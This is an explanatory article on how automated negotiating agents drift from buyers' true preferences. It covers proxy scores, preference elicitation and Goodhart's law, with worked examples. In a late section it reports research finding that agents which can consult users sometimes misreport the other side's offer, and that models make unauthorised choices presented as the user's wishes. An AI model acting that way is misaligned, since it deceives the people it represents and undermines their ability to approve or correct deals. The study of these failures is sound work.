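# How automated negotiators can drift from their buyers' true preferences

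## Bargaining through an automated agent

An automated negotiator is software that bargains on someone's behalf. It makes and answers offers and, if its instructions allow, closes the deal. The buyer is the person or firm that delegates a purchase, the buyer agent is the software, and the seller is the counterpart, which may be a person or another program. A buyer agent bargains to improve its score, a quantity that software can calculate, such as the price, and that stands in for what the buyer wants.

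Suppose a woman needs a family car this week and tells her agent to get the lowest total price. The agent talks a dealer down to $35,600 for a car in stock. The dealer then offers another $500 off if she will take an identical car from a shipment due in ten weeks. The agent accepts because $35,100 is a better result by its score. But the buyer has no other car, and renting one for ten weeks will cost her $2,000. She would have refused the deal if the agent had asked her.

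This buyer is fictional, but agents of the kind she used are on sale. CarEdge, an American car-buying service, offers an "AI Negotiator" that "targets the lowest OTD price, fees, and terms" (OTD means "out the door", the total with taxes and fees). Customers can review every message or leave the agent on autopilot. *This 30-year-old CEO says his AI negotiator can successfully haggle down* (Smith, 2025, in Fortune) describes a case in which the agent brought a Toyota RAV4 from a first quote of $37,356 to $35,600. The article does not suggest that the customer regretted buying the car. Still, the company's chief executive, Zach Shefska, has described what his customers want as "not even necessarily about getting the best price". He said they want nobody to take advantage of them, which is much harder to express as a number than price is.

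### Offers, deadlines and walking away

Most research on automated negotiation uses some version of the alternating-offers protocol, a set of rules for who may do what and when. One side proposes a deal, and the other either accepts it, which ends the talks, or rejects it and makes a counter-offer, to which the first side responds in the same way. In the version used in *An Autonomous Negotiating Agent Framework with Reinforcement Learning Based Strategies* (2021), either side may also walk away at any turn. Talks therefore end in agreement, in a walk-out or at a deadline, which the designers set in rounds or clock time. According to *Deep Learnable Strategy Templates for Multi-Issue Bilateral Negotiation* (2022), a deadline is useful in practice because two programs might otherwise negotiate forever, especially if neither loses anything by delaying.

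Delay usually makes a deal worth less. Theorists represent this loss with a discount factor, a number δ between 0 and 1 that multiplies the deal's value each round. *Multi-Issue Bargaining With Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes two players dividing a pie, part of which goes bad each round. With δ = 0.9, a $900 gain agreed in the third round is worth $900 × 0.9² = $729 in first-round terms.

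The economist Ariel Rubinstein worked out in 1982 how two perfectly rational and fully informed players would split such a pie with no deadline. The player who makes the first offer gets the share (1 − δ₂)/(1 − δ₁δ₂), where δ₁ is that player's own discount factor and δ₂ the other's. If both are 0.9, the opener gets about 53% of the pie. Raising only the opener's to 0.95, which means the opener is slightly more patient, increases that share to about 69%. A deadline shifts power towards whoever makes the last offer, because the other side can then only accept that offer or get nothing. In practice, neither side usually knows how much the other will concede, and each has to guess from the offers it receives.

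### What a deal is worth

*The current state of automated negotiation theory* (2020) defines a negotiator's reservation value as the least favourable proposal they still prefer to no agreement. When they are negotiating only the price, this is called the reservation price, which is the most a buyer will pay or the least a seller will accept.

In the car case, suppose another dealer an hour away has the same model in stock for $36,500. The buyer will then pay the first dealer at most $36,500, which is her reservation price. Suppose also that the first dealer would rather keep the car than sell it for less than $34,900. The $1,600 between those figures is the bargaining room. Any price inside it leaves both parties better off than no deal, and the price they settle on divides the $1,600 between them. At $35,600, the buyer gains a surplus of $900 compared with her reservation price, and the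 dealer gains a surplus of $700.

Surplus is easy to confuse with the "saving" that a negotiation service advertises. The RAV4 customer's saving of $1,756 is measured from an opening quote that the dealer chose. If the customer could have bought the same car elsewhere for $35,700, the surplus was $100.

In the single-issue bargaining described so far, the parties settle one number, but most purchases also involve non-price terms such as quality, warranty and delivery. *MiCRO for Multilateral Negotiations* (2025) gives the standard formal statement. Each issue *j* has a set *D*ⱼ of possible values, an offer ω picks one value for every issue, and the set of all possible offers is Ω = *D*₁ × *D*₂ × … × *D*ₘ. Each agent has a utility function, which assigns a number to every offer in Ω, and tries to reach an agreement with as high a number as possible. With 30 possible prices, ten delivery dates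 and two warranties, there are 600 possible deals, and an agent that scores only price gives the same score to all 20 deals at each price.

Having several issues complicates a negotiation, but it also lets the parties trade concessions. *Multi-Issue Negotiation with Deadlines* (2011) explains that when the parties care about different things, both gain if each gives way on what matters less to it. Waiting ten weeks costs the car buyer $2,000, which lowers the buyer's reservation price for the late car to $34,500. If the delay is worth $600 to the dealer, who can keep the car in stock for another customer, the dealer's reservation price falls to $34,300.

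| Deal | Buyer's surplus | Dealer's surplus |
|---|---|---|
| Car in stock, $35,600 | $900 | $700 |
| Car in ten weeks, $35,100 | −$600 | $800 |
| Car in stock, $36,000 | $500 | $1,100 |

Once the parties have agreed on the late deal at $35,100, both would gain by swapping it for the car in stock at $36,000. A buyer's agent that compares only prices will never propose the swap, because the car in stock costs $900 more. Trading price against delivery also requires both issues to be open at once, but under the sequential procedure that *Multi-Issue Bargaining With Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes, the parties settle one issue at a time in a fixed order.

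### Trained agents and prompted agents

Some developers train a negotiator on its score, usually through reinforcement learning. The software plays through many negotiations, receives a reward based on how each one ended, and adjusts its strategy to favor moves that led to high rewards. If the reward depends only on price, this training teaches the agent about delivery dates only where they affect the price.

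Other agents are language models given only instructions. The model reads a prompt that describes its role, the goods and its limits, and then bargains in ordinary sentences. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues, 2025) describes an international competition in which participants wrote and refined prompts, and the organisers ran more than 180,000 negotiations between the resulting agents. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, treat the prompt as the agent's mandate. Their prompt gave the payoff formulas, the cost of delay and the likelihood of different levels of demand, and left the model to decide what to offer. Commercial products can fall in between. Smith reports that CarEdge's agent runs on existing language models to which the company has added its own market data and negotiation training.

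A trained agent and a prompted one differ in optimisation pressure, meaning how hard an agent searches, or its developers train it, for a higher score. Reinforcement learning applies that pressure directly and repeatedly. A prompted agent receives the price instruction only as a sentence, alongside everything the model already learned about cars and the people who buy them, and it might well check whether the buyer can wait. But a firm can also apply optimisation pressure by rewriting its prompt until the average price stops falling, or by trying five models and keeping the one that gets the cheapest deals. This argument is based on how selection works in general and would need testing in actual negotiations.

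A deal can also disappoint because the agent bargained badly, even if its score was sound. If the agent had paid $36,400 for the car in stock, it would have pursued the right goal but negotiated poorly. Liang and Xu found errors of this sort among their weakest models, which accepted contracts that lost one party money in 19.2% of negotiations even though the prompts included the payoff formulas. A more capable negotiator would avoid these errors but would still accept the ten-week wait. It could well make such outcomes more common, since with the same instruction it would find more discounts of the same kind.

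### Goodhart's law and drift

The general worry about scores is known as Goodhart's law, a name that comes from monetary policy. In July 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart contributed "Problems of Monetary Management: The U.K. Experience" to a conference in Sydney, and the Reserve Bank of Australia published it the following year. The paper discussed monetary targeting, then a new doctrine. Some measure of the money supply had moved in step with the wider economy, so governments hoped to steer the economy by holding that measure to a target. Goodhart observed that any pattern of this kind in past data "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" for the purpose of control. This remark became better known than the rest of the paper, although he later called it a throwaway, according to Radix UK's *Goodhart's Law and the multiple covid cock-ups*.

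Some evidence for Goodhart's remark soon followed. *On Some Recent Developments in Monetary Economics*, a discussion paper from the same central bank, describes 1985 work by the economist Andersen, who compared measures of money across several developed economies. In each country, the measure that the authorities targeted had a different relationship to the economy from the measures they did not target. The paper suggests that people responded differently to money once it was a target. This comparison does not prove what caused the difference, but it fits Goodhart's remark well.

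In its everyday form, Goodhart's law holds that a measure tends to stop tracking its goal once people use it as a target. How much and how soon this happens varies, and a measure can fail in several ways.

The car purchase illustrates the law. Among deals for the same car with the same delivery date and warranty, the cheaper one is always better for the buyer, so price looks like a sensible score. But an agent that searches every available deal for the lowest price will also compare deals that differ in other respects, and among those the cheaper one is not always better.

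A deal ω has a score *s*(ω) and a true value *v*(ω), which is what the deal is worth to the buyer by her own informed preferences, counting everything she cares about. Drift is a fall in *v* as the agent improves *s*. When the agent swapped the car in stock for the late one, its score improved by $500. The deal's true value, which for this buyer is her surplus with the wait included, fell from $900 to −$600, a drift of $1,500. If the dealer had offered $2,500 off for waiting, the buyer would have come out $500 ahead and there would have been no drift, even though the agent would still have ignored the delivery date. Leaving something out of the score does harm only when the omitted thing gets worse by more than the score's improvement is worth.

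AI researchers face the same problem on a larger scale. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) discuss Goodhart's law as part of "robust delegation", the problem of building a successor more intelligent than oneself that will still pursue one's goals. They call it a special type of principal-agent problem, the economist's term for what can go wrong when one party acts for another. The party that delegates has all the power in one sense, because it decides what to build, but the successor is so much more capable that in another sense it has all the power. A car buyer faces a milder version of this problem. She chooses the score, but her agent sees the offers, and when the agent runs on autopilot she may not learn which ones it turned down.

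### Where buyers use such agents

As recently as 2017, Baarslag, Kaisers and colleagues wrote in *When Will Negotiation Agents Be Able to Represent Us?* that truly autonomous negotiators had rarely reached real-world use. One obstacle they listed was the lack of an accurate model of the user's preferences, which users were often unwilling or unable to supply.

Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone now use AI agents to handle supplier deals at scale (MIT Sloan, 2026). *How AI Is Reshaping Supplier Negotiations* (Revilla and Saenz, 2025) describes a system at Walmart that negotiates replenishment terms for frequently purchased, low-margin items without human approval, whereas at Maersk a human expert approves the final agreement. An approval step like Maersk's would have given the car buyer a chance to say no.

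Pactum, which supplies negotiation software to Walmart, says its customers include more than 50 large companies with $55 billion of spending under management, and that Honeywell alone has carried out over 2,500 autonomous negotiations. Clients' staff set the strategy, limits and approvals. The results Pactum advertises are mostly easy to count: cost reductions of 1 to 7%, better payment terms and shorter processing times. These measures don't show whether the goods bought under those contracts were as good as before.

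Consumers have agents too, though many of these shop without haggling. PYMNTS's *Walmart and Home Depot Set the Rules for AI Shoppers* (2026) describes how an agent can now fill a grocery cart and pay for it, while each retailer decides whether to allow it. On 21 October 2026, Walmart announced its own entry point for agents, the Agent Gateway. It will start as a trial for companies and developers, with controls over what the software can buy and see, according to EconoTimes' *Walmart Prepares AI Shopping Gateway With Customer Purchase Controls* (2026). Agents more often bargain for consumers where prices were always negotiable, as with cars. According to Smith, CarEdge's agent was deployed over 10,000 times within two months of its launch in July 2025. The AI company Anthropic has gone further in a demonstration called Project Deal, in which agents running on its Claude model traded employees'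 real belongings with no person involved in the individual deals, as Liang and Xu describe.

Buyers delegate bargaining because a lower price is usually good for them, and that is probably true for most of these purchases. The difficulty is identifying when a better score for the agent means a worse deal for the buyer, as with a cheaper car that arrives ten weeks late.

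## Turning a buyer's preferences into a score

The car buyer gave her agent one number to minimise, but she could have given it a score that counted delivery and warranty as well as price. To build that score, she or a developer would have to list the issues, assign a value to every option within each issue, and weight the issues by importance. The agent receives only the result, so a mistake at any step becomes part of its score.

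### Adding up the issues

Researchers usually combine the issues with an additive utility function. Bagga, Paoletti and Stathis (2020), in *Learnable Strategies for Bilateral Agent Negotiation over Multiple Issues*, write it as

*U*(ω) = *w*₁*e*₁(*v*₁) + *w*₂*e*₂(*v*₂) + … + *w*ₙ*e*ₙ(*v*ₙ)

Here *v*ᵢ is the option the parties agree on for issue *i*, *e*ᵢ turns that option into a number, and *w*ᵢ is the issue's weight. The weights add up to 1.

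The car buyer's price range runs from $36,500, which gets a value of 0, to $34,500, which gets 1. For delivery time, a ten-week wait gets 0 and immediate delivery gets 1. The wait costs her $2,000, the same as the difference between the two prices, so price and delivery time each get a weight of 0.5.

| Deal | Price value | Delivery value | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car in stock, $35,600 | 0.45 | 1 | 0.725 |
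| Car in ten weeks, $35,100 | 0.70 | 0 | 0.350 |

The full scale from 0 to 1 is worth $4,000 to her, so the gap of 0.375 equals the $1,500 she lost when her agent took the late car. An agent using this score would have turned down the dealer's offer.

A weight only makes sense together with the range of options it covers, so a buyer who calls delivery "fairly important" has not yet supplied one. Braziunas and Boutilier (2007), in *Minimax regret based elicitation of generalized additive utilities*, define a weight as the difference in utility between an issue's best and worst options, with everything else held fixed. If the dealer's slowest delivery were forty weeks, the weight on delivery would have to rise, even though the buyer dislikes waiting as much as before.

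Adding up the issues also assumes that the value of one doesn't depend on another. Suppose the dealer can lend the buyer a car. The loan car is worth $2,000 to her if she has to wait for her own car and nothing if she gets it today, so no single value for "loan car" is right. According to Braziunas and Boutilier, an additive score can represent a buyer's preferences if and only if she is indifferent between any two gambles that give each option of each issue the same probability. Suppose one coin toss gives her either her car today without a loan car or her car late with one. A second gives her either her car today with a loan car or her car late without one. Both give her a 50% chance of waiting and a 50% chance of a loan car. But she would prefer the first, because it never leaves her without transport, so an additive score cannot represent her preferences.

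The remedy is to treat delivery and the loan car as one combined issue, which is roughly what Braziunas and Boutilier's "generalized additive" functions do. They require asking the buyer more elaborate questions, though, and people find it hard to compare deals on more than five or six attributes at a time. Additive scores are popular largely because they let a buyer consider one issue at a time.

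### Estimating a score from a ranking

Few buyers could write down their weights, but most can say which of two deals they prefer. If the car buyer would rather have the car in stock at $36,000 than the late one at $35,100, avoiding the wait must be worth more than $900 to her. The agent still doesn't know whether it is worth $1,000 or $5,000. Researchers call this preference uncertainty.

The Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC), an annual contest between research groups, made turning a user's preferences into a score its main challenge in 2019. The organisers took scenarios with a known additive utility function, used it to rank a random selection of possible deals, and gave each agent only the ranking. They then scored the agents' deals with the hidden function. Aydoğan, Baarslag and colleagues (2020) report in *Challenges and Main Results of the Automated Negotiating Agents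 Competition (ANAC) 2019* that the winner, AgentGG, averaged 0.76 out of 1, and the weakest of the 21 agents averaged 0.32. They conclude that agents can reconstruct enough of a user's utility function from a partial ranking to negotiate well. However, an agent could score badly either by misreading its user or by bargaining poorly, and the scores don't separate the two. The organisers also used only additive functions, and a real buyer's preferences may not be additive.

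Before bargaining starts, Bagga and colleagues' agent, ANESIA, searches for the weights and option values that best reproduce the user's ranking of the sample deals. It measures the fit with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for opposite ones. Bagga and colleagues tested these estimates separately in eight scenarios. With 5% of all possible deals ranked, ANESIA put between 63% and 85% of deals in the right order. With 10% ranked, the range was 70% to 90%.

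These results are good, but the samples were sometimes larger than any buyer would rank. The largest scenario had 15,625 possible deals, so a 5% sample meant ranking about 780 of them. And although the larger sample improved the order in all 16 tests, it made the estimated values less accurate in 13 of them. An agent needs only the order to choose between two available deals, but to decide whether to risk losing one deal in the hope of a better one, it also needs an estimate of how much better the other would be.

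Braziunas and Boutilier's method avoids settling on one estimate. It keeps every utility function that fits the buyer's answers so far, and for each deal *x* it works out the most the buyer could lose by taking *x* instead of some other available deal *x*′:

maximum regret of *x* = the largest possible *u*(*x*′) − *u*(*x*), over all such *x*′ and *u*

The agent then picks the deal with the smallest maximum regret. Suppose it knows only that a ten-week wait costs the car buyer somewhere between nothing and $2,500. Taking the car in stock at $35,600 could cost her at most the $500 discount, while taking the late car could cost her as much as $2,000. The agent therefore chooses the car in stock, without learning exactly what the wait costs her.

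If the maximum regret is still too high, the agent asks another question. Braziunas and Boutilier tried this on a car-rental problem with 26 attributes and about 61 billion possible configurations. With simulated users, most of their questioning strategies cut the maximum regret from 0.30 to 0.05 in fewer than 40 questions.

### When another question is worth the bother

Forty questions may be reasonable before a large contract, but few people would answer that many about a rental car. ANAC's 2020 contest therefore gave agents a partial ranking and penalized them for each further question they asked the user. *Baseline Strategies for the ANAC Automated Negotiation League* describes agents that ran two parallel processes, one to question the user and one to bargain.

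Baarslag and Kaisers (2017), in *The Value of Information in Automated Negotiation*, had already proposed a rule for deciding whether to ask the user a question. The agent estimates how well the negotiation will go on average if it hears the answer first, and subtracts how well it will go if it acts now. The difference is the expected value of information (EVOI). The agent should ask only if the EVOI outweighs the bother to the user.

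In their example, an agent trades energy for Alice and can offer her neighbour two deals, one after the other. Deal *x* is worth a known amount *u*ₓ to Alice, on a scale from 0 to 1. Deal *y* is equally likely to be worth any amount from 1/2 to 1, so it is worth 3/4 on average. The neighbour would accept *x* with probability αₓ and *y* with probability α_y. If *u*ₓ is below 3/4, the agent should propose *y* first and offer *x* only if the neighbour rejects *y*.

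The agent can also ask Alice whether *y* is worth more than 3/4 to her. If she says yes, *y* looks even better and the plan stays the same. If she says no, the average value of *y* drops to 5/8, and when *u*ₓ is higher than that the agent should propose *x* first instead. The change of order gains *u*ₓ − 5/8, but only if the neighbour would have accepted either deal, because otherwise the order makes no difference. Alice has an even chance of saying no, so for *u*ₓ between 5/8 and 3/4

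EVOI = ½ × (*u*ₓ − 5/8) × αₓα_y = (*u*ₓ/2 − 5/16) × αₓα_y

With *u*ₓ = 0.7 and an 80% chance of acceptance for each deal, the EVOI is 0.0375 × 0.64 = 0.024. The agent should ask Alice the question if the bother to her is less than 2.4% of the value of the best possible result. If *u*ₓ is below 5/8, neither answer would change the plan, so the question has no value.

Baarslag and Kaisers tested the rule in three standard scenarios, with 258 possible yes-or-no questions. It beat a strategy of asking the question that would most reduce the agent's uncertainty about the user, because much of that uncertainty concerned deals that were unlikely to happen. It also beat asking nothing whenever the penalty for a question was less than 6% of the maximum utility. The test conditions were easy, because the simulated user always answered truthfully and the opponent made no offers of its own. The rule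 also plans only one question ahead, because planning a whole series generally takes too much computation.

The same trade-off arises with language models. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, applied a similar rule to models that book flights and shop online, and found that it matched or beat hand-tuned thresholds. Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Less, Ask Better*, tested eight models on customer-service tasks, including a shopping task in which the simulated customer mentioned dietary needs, package size and a price limit only when asked. In these tests, however, a version of Dong and colleagues' rule earned slightly less reward than unlimited questioning and took up slightly more of the user's attention. A limit of one to three questions cut the attention required by 36 to 73% and kept 86 to 94% of the reward. Models that asked more questions did not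 reliably gain more from them.

### Misjudged weights and omitted issues

A score can misrepresent a buyer because it gives an issue the wrong weight or because it leaves the issue out. A household budget shows how differently the two errors can behave. An agent divides a fixed budget between food and heating, and the household's utility is

*u* = *c*₁ ln *f*₁ + *c*₂ ln *f*₂

where *f*₁ and *f*₂ are the shares of the budget spent on each good and *c*₁ and *c*₂ are the weights. The logarithm means that each extra dollar spent on a good helps less than the one before. The best split is the one at which another dollar would help equally on either good, so that *c*₁/*f*₁ = *c*₂/*f*₂. Since the shares add up to 1, each good should get a share equal to its share of the total weight, *C* = *c*₁ + *c*₂.

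An agent with mistaken weights follows the same rule and spends in the wrong proportions. If the correct shares are *p*₁ and *p*₂ and the agent's are *q*₁ and *q*₂, subtracting one utility from the other gives

loss = *C* × [*p*₁ ln(*p*₁/*q*₁) + *p*₂ ln(*p*₂/*q*₂)]

The part in brackets is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of proportions is from another. With true weights of 0.5 and 0.5 and estimates of 0.7 and 0.3, it is 0.5 × (−0.336) + 0.5 × 0.511, or about 0.087. Multiplying the whole budget by *k* changes utility by *C* ln *k*, so each loss can also be expressed in money.

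| Agent's weights (true weights 0.5 and 0.5) | Loss, as a multiple of *C* | Equivalent cut in the budget |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 and 0.3 | 0.09 | 8% |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.51 | 40% |
| 0.99 and 0.01 | 1.61 | 80% |
| 1 and 0 | unbounded | 100% |

The first agent's mistake is fairly large, but it does no more harm than losing 8% of the budget. The last agent's score is minus infinity, because it spends nothing on heating and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity.

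This loss is infinite because of the choice of a logarithm, which treats having no heating at all as infinitely bad. In the car purchase, the score is additive, so leaving out delivery can cost the buyer at most $2,000, the value of delivery's whole range.

Even so, the two errors lead to different choices. With weights of 0.7 on price and 0.3 on delivery, the agent would act as if a ten-week wait cost the buyer $857 (0.3/0.7 × $2,000). It would wrongly accept a $1,000 discount for waiting but still refuse the dealer's $500. An agent that leaves delivery out would accept the ten-week wait for even a $1 discount.

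Asking more questions can correct a misjudged weight, but the methods described so far offer no way to discover a missing issue. ANESIA works with a fixed list of issues, and Baarslag and Kaisers's questions all concern deals already on the agent's list. Braziunas and Boutilier take the structure of the utility function as given. If nobody has listed delivery, the agent would still buy the late car even if the buyer answered every question honestly and its estimate fit her answers perfectly. The agent's calculated regret could even be zero, because the calculation includes only the attributes on its list.

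In 2017, Baarslag and colleagues named accurate representation of the user's preferences as one of the main obstacles to autonomous negotiation. Ordinary users lack the expertise to describe a purchase formally, and the researchers warned that a wrong description leads to bad deals ("garbage in, garbage out"). An expert can write the description, but then users may not understand it well enough to correct it. Baarslag and colleagues suggested keeping two models, a detailed one for the agent and a simpler one for talking to the user.

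They also doubted that people have stable preferences for an agent to extract. The same person can rank two outcomes differently depending on whether they look like gains or losses. Whether people accept a deal depends on its terms, but also on how they feel about themselves, the process and their relationship with the other side. CarEdge's customers, who don't want to be taken advantage of, seem to care about some of these things, which a score for the final terms would leave out.

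### Interviews by language models

Language models have made it easier to ask buyers about their preferences. A buyer can now explain in ordinary sentences that she has no other car, and Anthropic's Project Deal used interviews to find out what its participants wanted. In *Accelerated Preference Elicitation with LLM-Based Proxies*, Huang, Lock and colleagues (2025) used language models to question bidders in auctions for bundles of goods. Their best design reached nearly efficient results with a fifth as many questions as a classical method.

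Models can also be good at inferring what people care about. In *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation*, Bergen and Kraus (2026) had 38 students prepare for a dispute between roommates over chores, guests and quiet hours by talking to either a language-model system or a professional mediator. The system's estimates of their preferences and attitudes had a typical error of 0.61, against 0.95 for the mediators. However, 36.6% of its messages contained affirming remarks, about twice the mediators' rate. Its users rated the issues as slightly more important afterward, while the mediators' clients rated them as less important. The groups were small, but the result suggests that an interviewer can shift the weights it is trying to measure. Bergen and Kraus later reduced the share of messages with affirming remarks to 16.8% by changing the prompts.

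Language models could help more by finding omitted issues. A model already has information that car buyers care about delivery dates, so it could raise the subject unprompted. *Beyond expert users* (Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin, 2026) tested how well models do this with shoppers who don't know which features matter. In the paper's terms, shoppers can state a preference about a "search" feature, such as price, when asked. They need to see examples to judge an "experience" feature, and they need an explanation to judge a "credence" feature, such as the type of fabric.

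The researchers first asked 25 people about ten features of a sweater. Every participant needed examples or an explanation for at least one feature, and most could then state a preference. The researchers then had five models advise simulated shoppers who behaved the same way. Claude Sonnet 4.6 led to the right product 94.3% of the time when it received the shopper's full preferences, but only 27.6% of the time when it had to learn them in a five-turn conversation. No model drew out more than 54% of a shopper's preferences. The models asked many questions, but none volunteered explanations of technical features. When the researchers replaced one model's product descriptions with complete ones, its success rate rose from 36% to 46%. The best models of late 2026 are newer than these and may do better, but shoppers would still be unable to answer questions about features they have never heard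 of.

Some preferences form only during the conversation. The car buyer, for example, might not think about how she would get to work until the dealer mentions a ten-week wait. *AcCoRD (2026)* includes such cases in a test of 100 scenarios, along with preferences that users withhold and preferences that nothing on offer can satisfy. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the strongest model tested, satisfied all of a user's preferences less than 30% of the time.

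Talking to the user can also improve results without making the score more accurate. *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (Pan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) compared agents that could consult a simulated user with agents that had the user's full preferences in their prompt. Consulting raised payouts by 13.7% on average, and a conversation only at the start raised them by 7.0%. Since the other agents already had all the preferences, the gain probably came from the user's guidance on how hard to push. There was also no gain in the two games where the parties divided several kinds of goods, where knowing the weights should help most. In 14.3% of games, agents that could consult misbehaved towards their own users, for example by misreporting the other side's offer. That could undermine a plan to have the buyer approve each deal.

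An interview also helps only if the agent notices when it needs one. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models (2026)* reports that leading models systematically fail to tell whether a user's stated preferences determine what to do. An agent built on such a model may make a choice the user never authorised and present it as what the user wanted. The car buyer's instruction to get the lowest total price didn't determine whether she would wait ten weeks, but her agent acted as if it did.

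## Why maximising an imperfect score can fail

Any score a buyer could write down will be inaccurate for some deals, but that alone doesn't make it harmful. Suppose a score in dollars is never more than $200 away from the true value of any deal the agent could reach. The highest-scoring deal is then worth at most $400 less to the buyer than the best available deal, because the score can be at most $200 too low for the best deal and $200 too high for the chosen one. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) gives the general rule that if the error is at most ε for every option, the highest-scoring option is worth at most 2ε less than the best one.

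The rule requires a limit on the error for every option, including options nobody has checked. A price-only score has no error among identical cars in stock, but its error on the late car is $2,000, and the agent finds that car because it is cheap. Whether an imperfect score does harm therefore depends on whether searching for high scores leads the agent to deals with large errors. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four ways in which optimisation can break the link between a score and a goal: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

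### Picking the best of 20 offers

Regressional failure is the simplest of the four. A deal can score highly because it is good or because the score overstates its value, and the top-scoring deal usually does so for both reasons.

Suppose a firm is buying office chairs and its agent has 20 offers. The chairs' true net values (value minus price) have a standard deviation of $10. The agent estimates these net values from product descriptions, and its errors also have a standard deviation of $10. The net values and errors are normally distributed and independent, so a good chair is as likely to be overrated as a bad one.

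The scores then have a standard deviation of √(10² + 10²), or about $14.14. The highest of 20 draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the winning chair scores about 1.87 × $14.14 = $26 above average. Values and errors contribute equally to the spread of scores, so on average half of this lead comes from error, and the winning chair is worth only about $13 more than the average chair.

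A firm that expected to gain $26 will be disappointed, but it is still $13 better off than if it had picked a chair at random. An agent that made no errors would have gained the firm about $19. *Photons = Tokens* (2026) gives the general formula: if ρ is the correlation between score and true value, a share ρ² of the winner's lead is real and the rest is error. Here ρ² is 0.5.

Searching through more offers increases both the winner's true value and the error in its score. With 1,000 offers, the winner scores about $46 above average and is worth about $23 above average. The firm's disappointment and its gain have both grown from $13 to $23. Manheim and Garrabrant say that no inexact measure can avoid this kind of failure, although higher scores still go with higher true values.

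Regressional errors can cause drift when some estimates are more reliable than others. Suppose the firm's usual supplier offers a chair that the firm knows to be worth $20 more than average. An agent that compares raw scores would reject it for the chair that scores $26 but is worth only $13. Demski and Garrabrant note that this problem is also called the optimizer's curse, and describe a Bayesian correction. The agent moves each estimate towards the average, and moves less reliable estimates further. Here it would halve the scores of the 20 new chairs, leave the familiar chair at $20 and choose the familiar chair. However, the correct calculation is often impractical, and its accuracy depends on the agent's assumptions about its own errors.

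### When a pattern stops holding

Extremal failure happens when the highest scores belong to deals unlike the ones the score's designers had in mind. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two versions. In one, the score is a simplification that works only over the usual range. A factory's agent might count each day of delay as a $50 cost, which matches the factory's experience with delays of up to a week. Because this score puts the cost of a 30-day delay at only $1,500, the agent accepts one in return for $2,000 off, and the production line runs out of parts and stops.

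In the other version, the relationship between score and value really does change at some point. A used car priced 5% below market is probably a bargain, while one priced 50% below may well have flood damage. Demski and Garrabrant consider extremal failure especially hard to anticipate, because there may be no sign of it while optimisation is weak. For example, an agent that had only won 5% discounts could have a perfect record.

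Causal failure happens when the score relies on a sign of quality and the agent changes the sign without changing the quality. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives an example from language model training. Longer answers may be better on average because they contain more information, but rewarding length can produce longer answers that are no better.

Washing machines with long warranties may be more reliable, because makers of reliable machines can afford to offer them. An agent choosing between existing offers can therefore use the warranty as a clue to reliability. But if the agent persuades a seller to add three years to the warranty, the machine will break down as often as before. The longer warranty is worth something, but a score that treats it as evidence of reliability would overstate its value. Negotiators are probably more exposed to this failure than ordinary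 shoppers, because their job is to change the terms.

Adversarial failure involves someone with different goals, such as a seller who notices that the agent looks only at price and cuts spending on everything else. Demski and Garrabrant suggest that the four kinds tend to appear in sequence as optimisation increases, with regressional failure first and adversarial failure last. Negotiations may not follow that order, because even a weak buyer agent faces a seller with opposing interests from the first offer.

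The four kinds of failure also overlap. The car buyer's ten-week wait was an extremal failure, since price was a good guide to the buyer's preferences only among cars available immediately. If the dealer knew that the agent ignored delivery dates, it was an adversarial failure too.

### Rare but enormous errors

In the chair example, more searching always helped the firm because very large errors are extremely rare in a normal distribution. The agent would overrate a chair by more than $40 only about once in 30,000 offers.

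Suppose the agent also misreads one product description in every 1,000 and overrates that chair by $1,000 to $1 million. A misread chair always beats the others, but on average its true value is no higher than a randomly chosen chair's.

| Offers compared | Winner's true value above average, normal errors only | Winner's true value above average, with misreadings |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | $13 | $13 |
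| 100 | $18 | $16 |
| 1,000 | $23 | $8 |
| 10,000 | $27 | $0 |

If its agent sometimes misreads offers, the firm does better when the agent compares 100 offers than when it compares 1,000. An agent that compares 10,000 will almost certainly misread at least one, and its search will then be worth nothing to the firm.

The misreadings roughly follow what statisticians call a heavy-tailed distribution, in which the probability of a large error falls more slowly than any exponential curve. Formally, an error *x* is heavy-tailed if, for every positive *t*, e^(*tz*) × P(*x* > *z*) grows without limit as *z* increases. When two independent heavy-tailed quantities add up to something very large, usually only one of them is very large.

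In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) studied an agent that accepts only options that score above a threshold, and keeps raising the threshold. They assumed that each score is the option's true value plus an error independent of that value. If the error's tail is heavy, and sufficiently heavier than the tail of true value, the accepted options end up no better on average than the full set of options. If the error's tail is light enough and there is no limit to how good an option can be, the average true value of the accepted options rises without limit.

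In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025), Majka and El-Mhamdi define four possible outcomes as the threshold rises.

| Outcome | What happens among the accepted options |
|---|---|
| No Goodhart | Score and true value stay correlated, and average true value approaches its maximum |
| Benign | The correlation fades to zero, but average true value still approaches its maximum |
| Weak | Average true value stays below some level short of its maximum |
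| Strong | Average true value falls to its minimum |

The chair purchase is benign with normal errors. With misreadings it is weak, because the firm ends up with an average chair rather than a terrible one.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, use the labels a little differently, calling the effect weak if score and true value are uncorrelated among the top options and strong if the correlation is negative. A negative correlation is possible when errors follow a power law, a type of heavy tail in which errors above a given amount tend to exceed it by a fixed proportion. Suppose this proportion is one half and the agent considers only chairs that score at least $100 above average. A chair worth $20 more than average needs an error of at least $80 to qualify, and its error will average $120, for a score of $140. A chair worth $20 less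 than average needs an error of at least $120, and its error will average $180, for a score of $160, so the worse chair tends to score higher among those that qualify.

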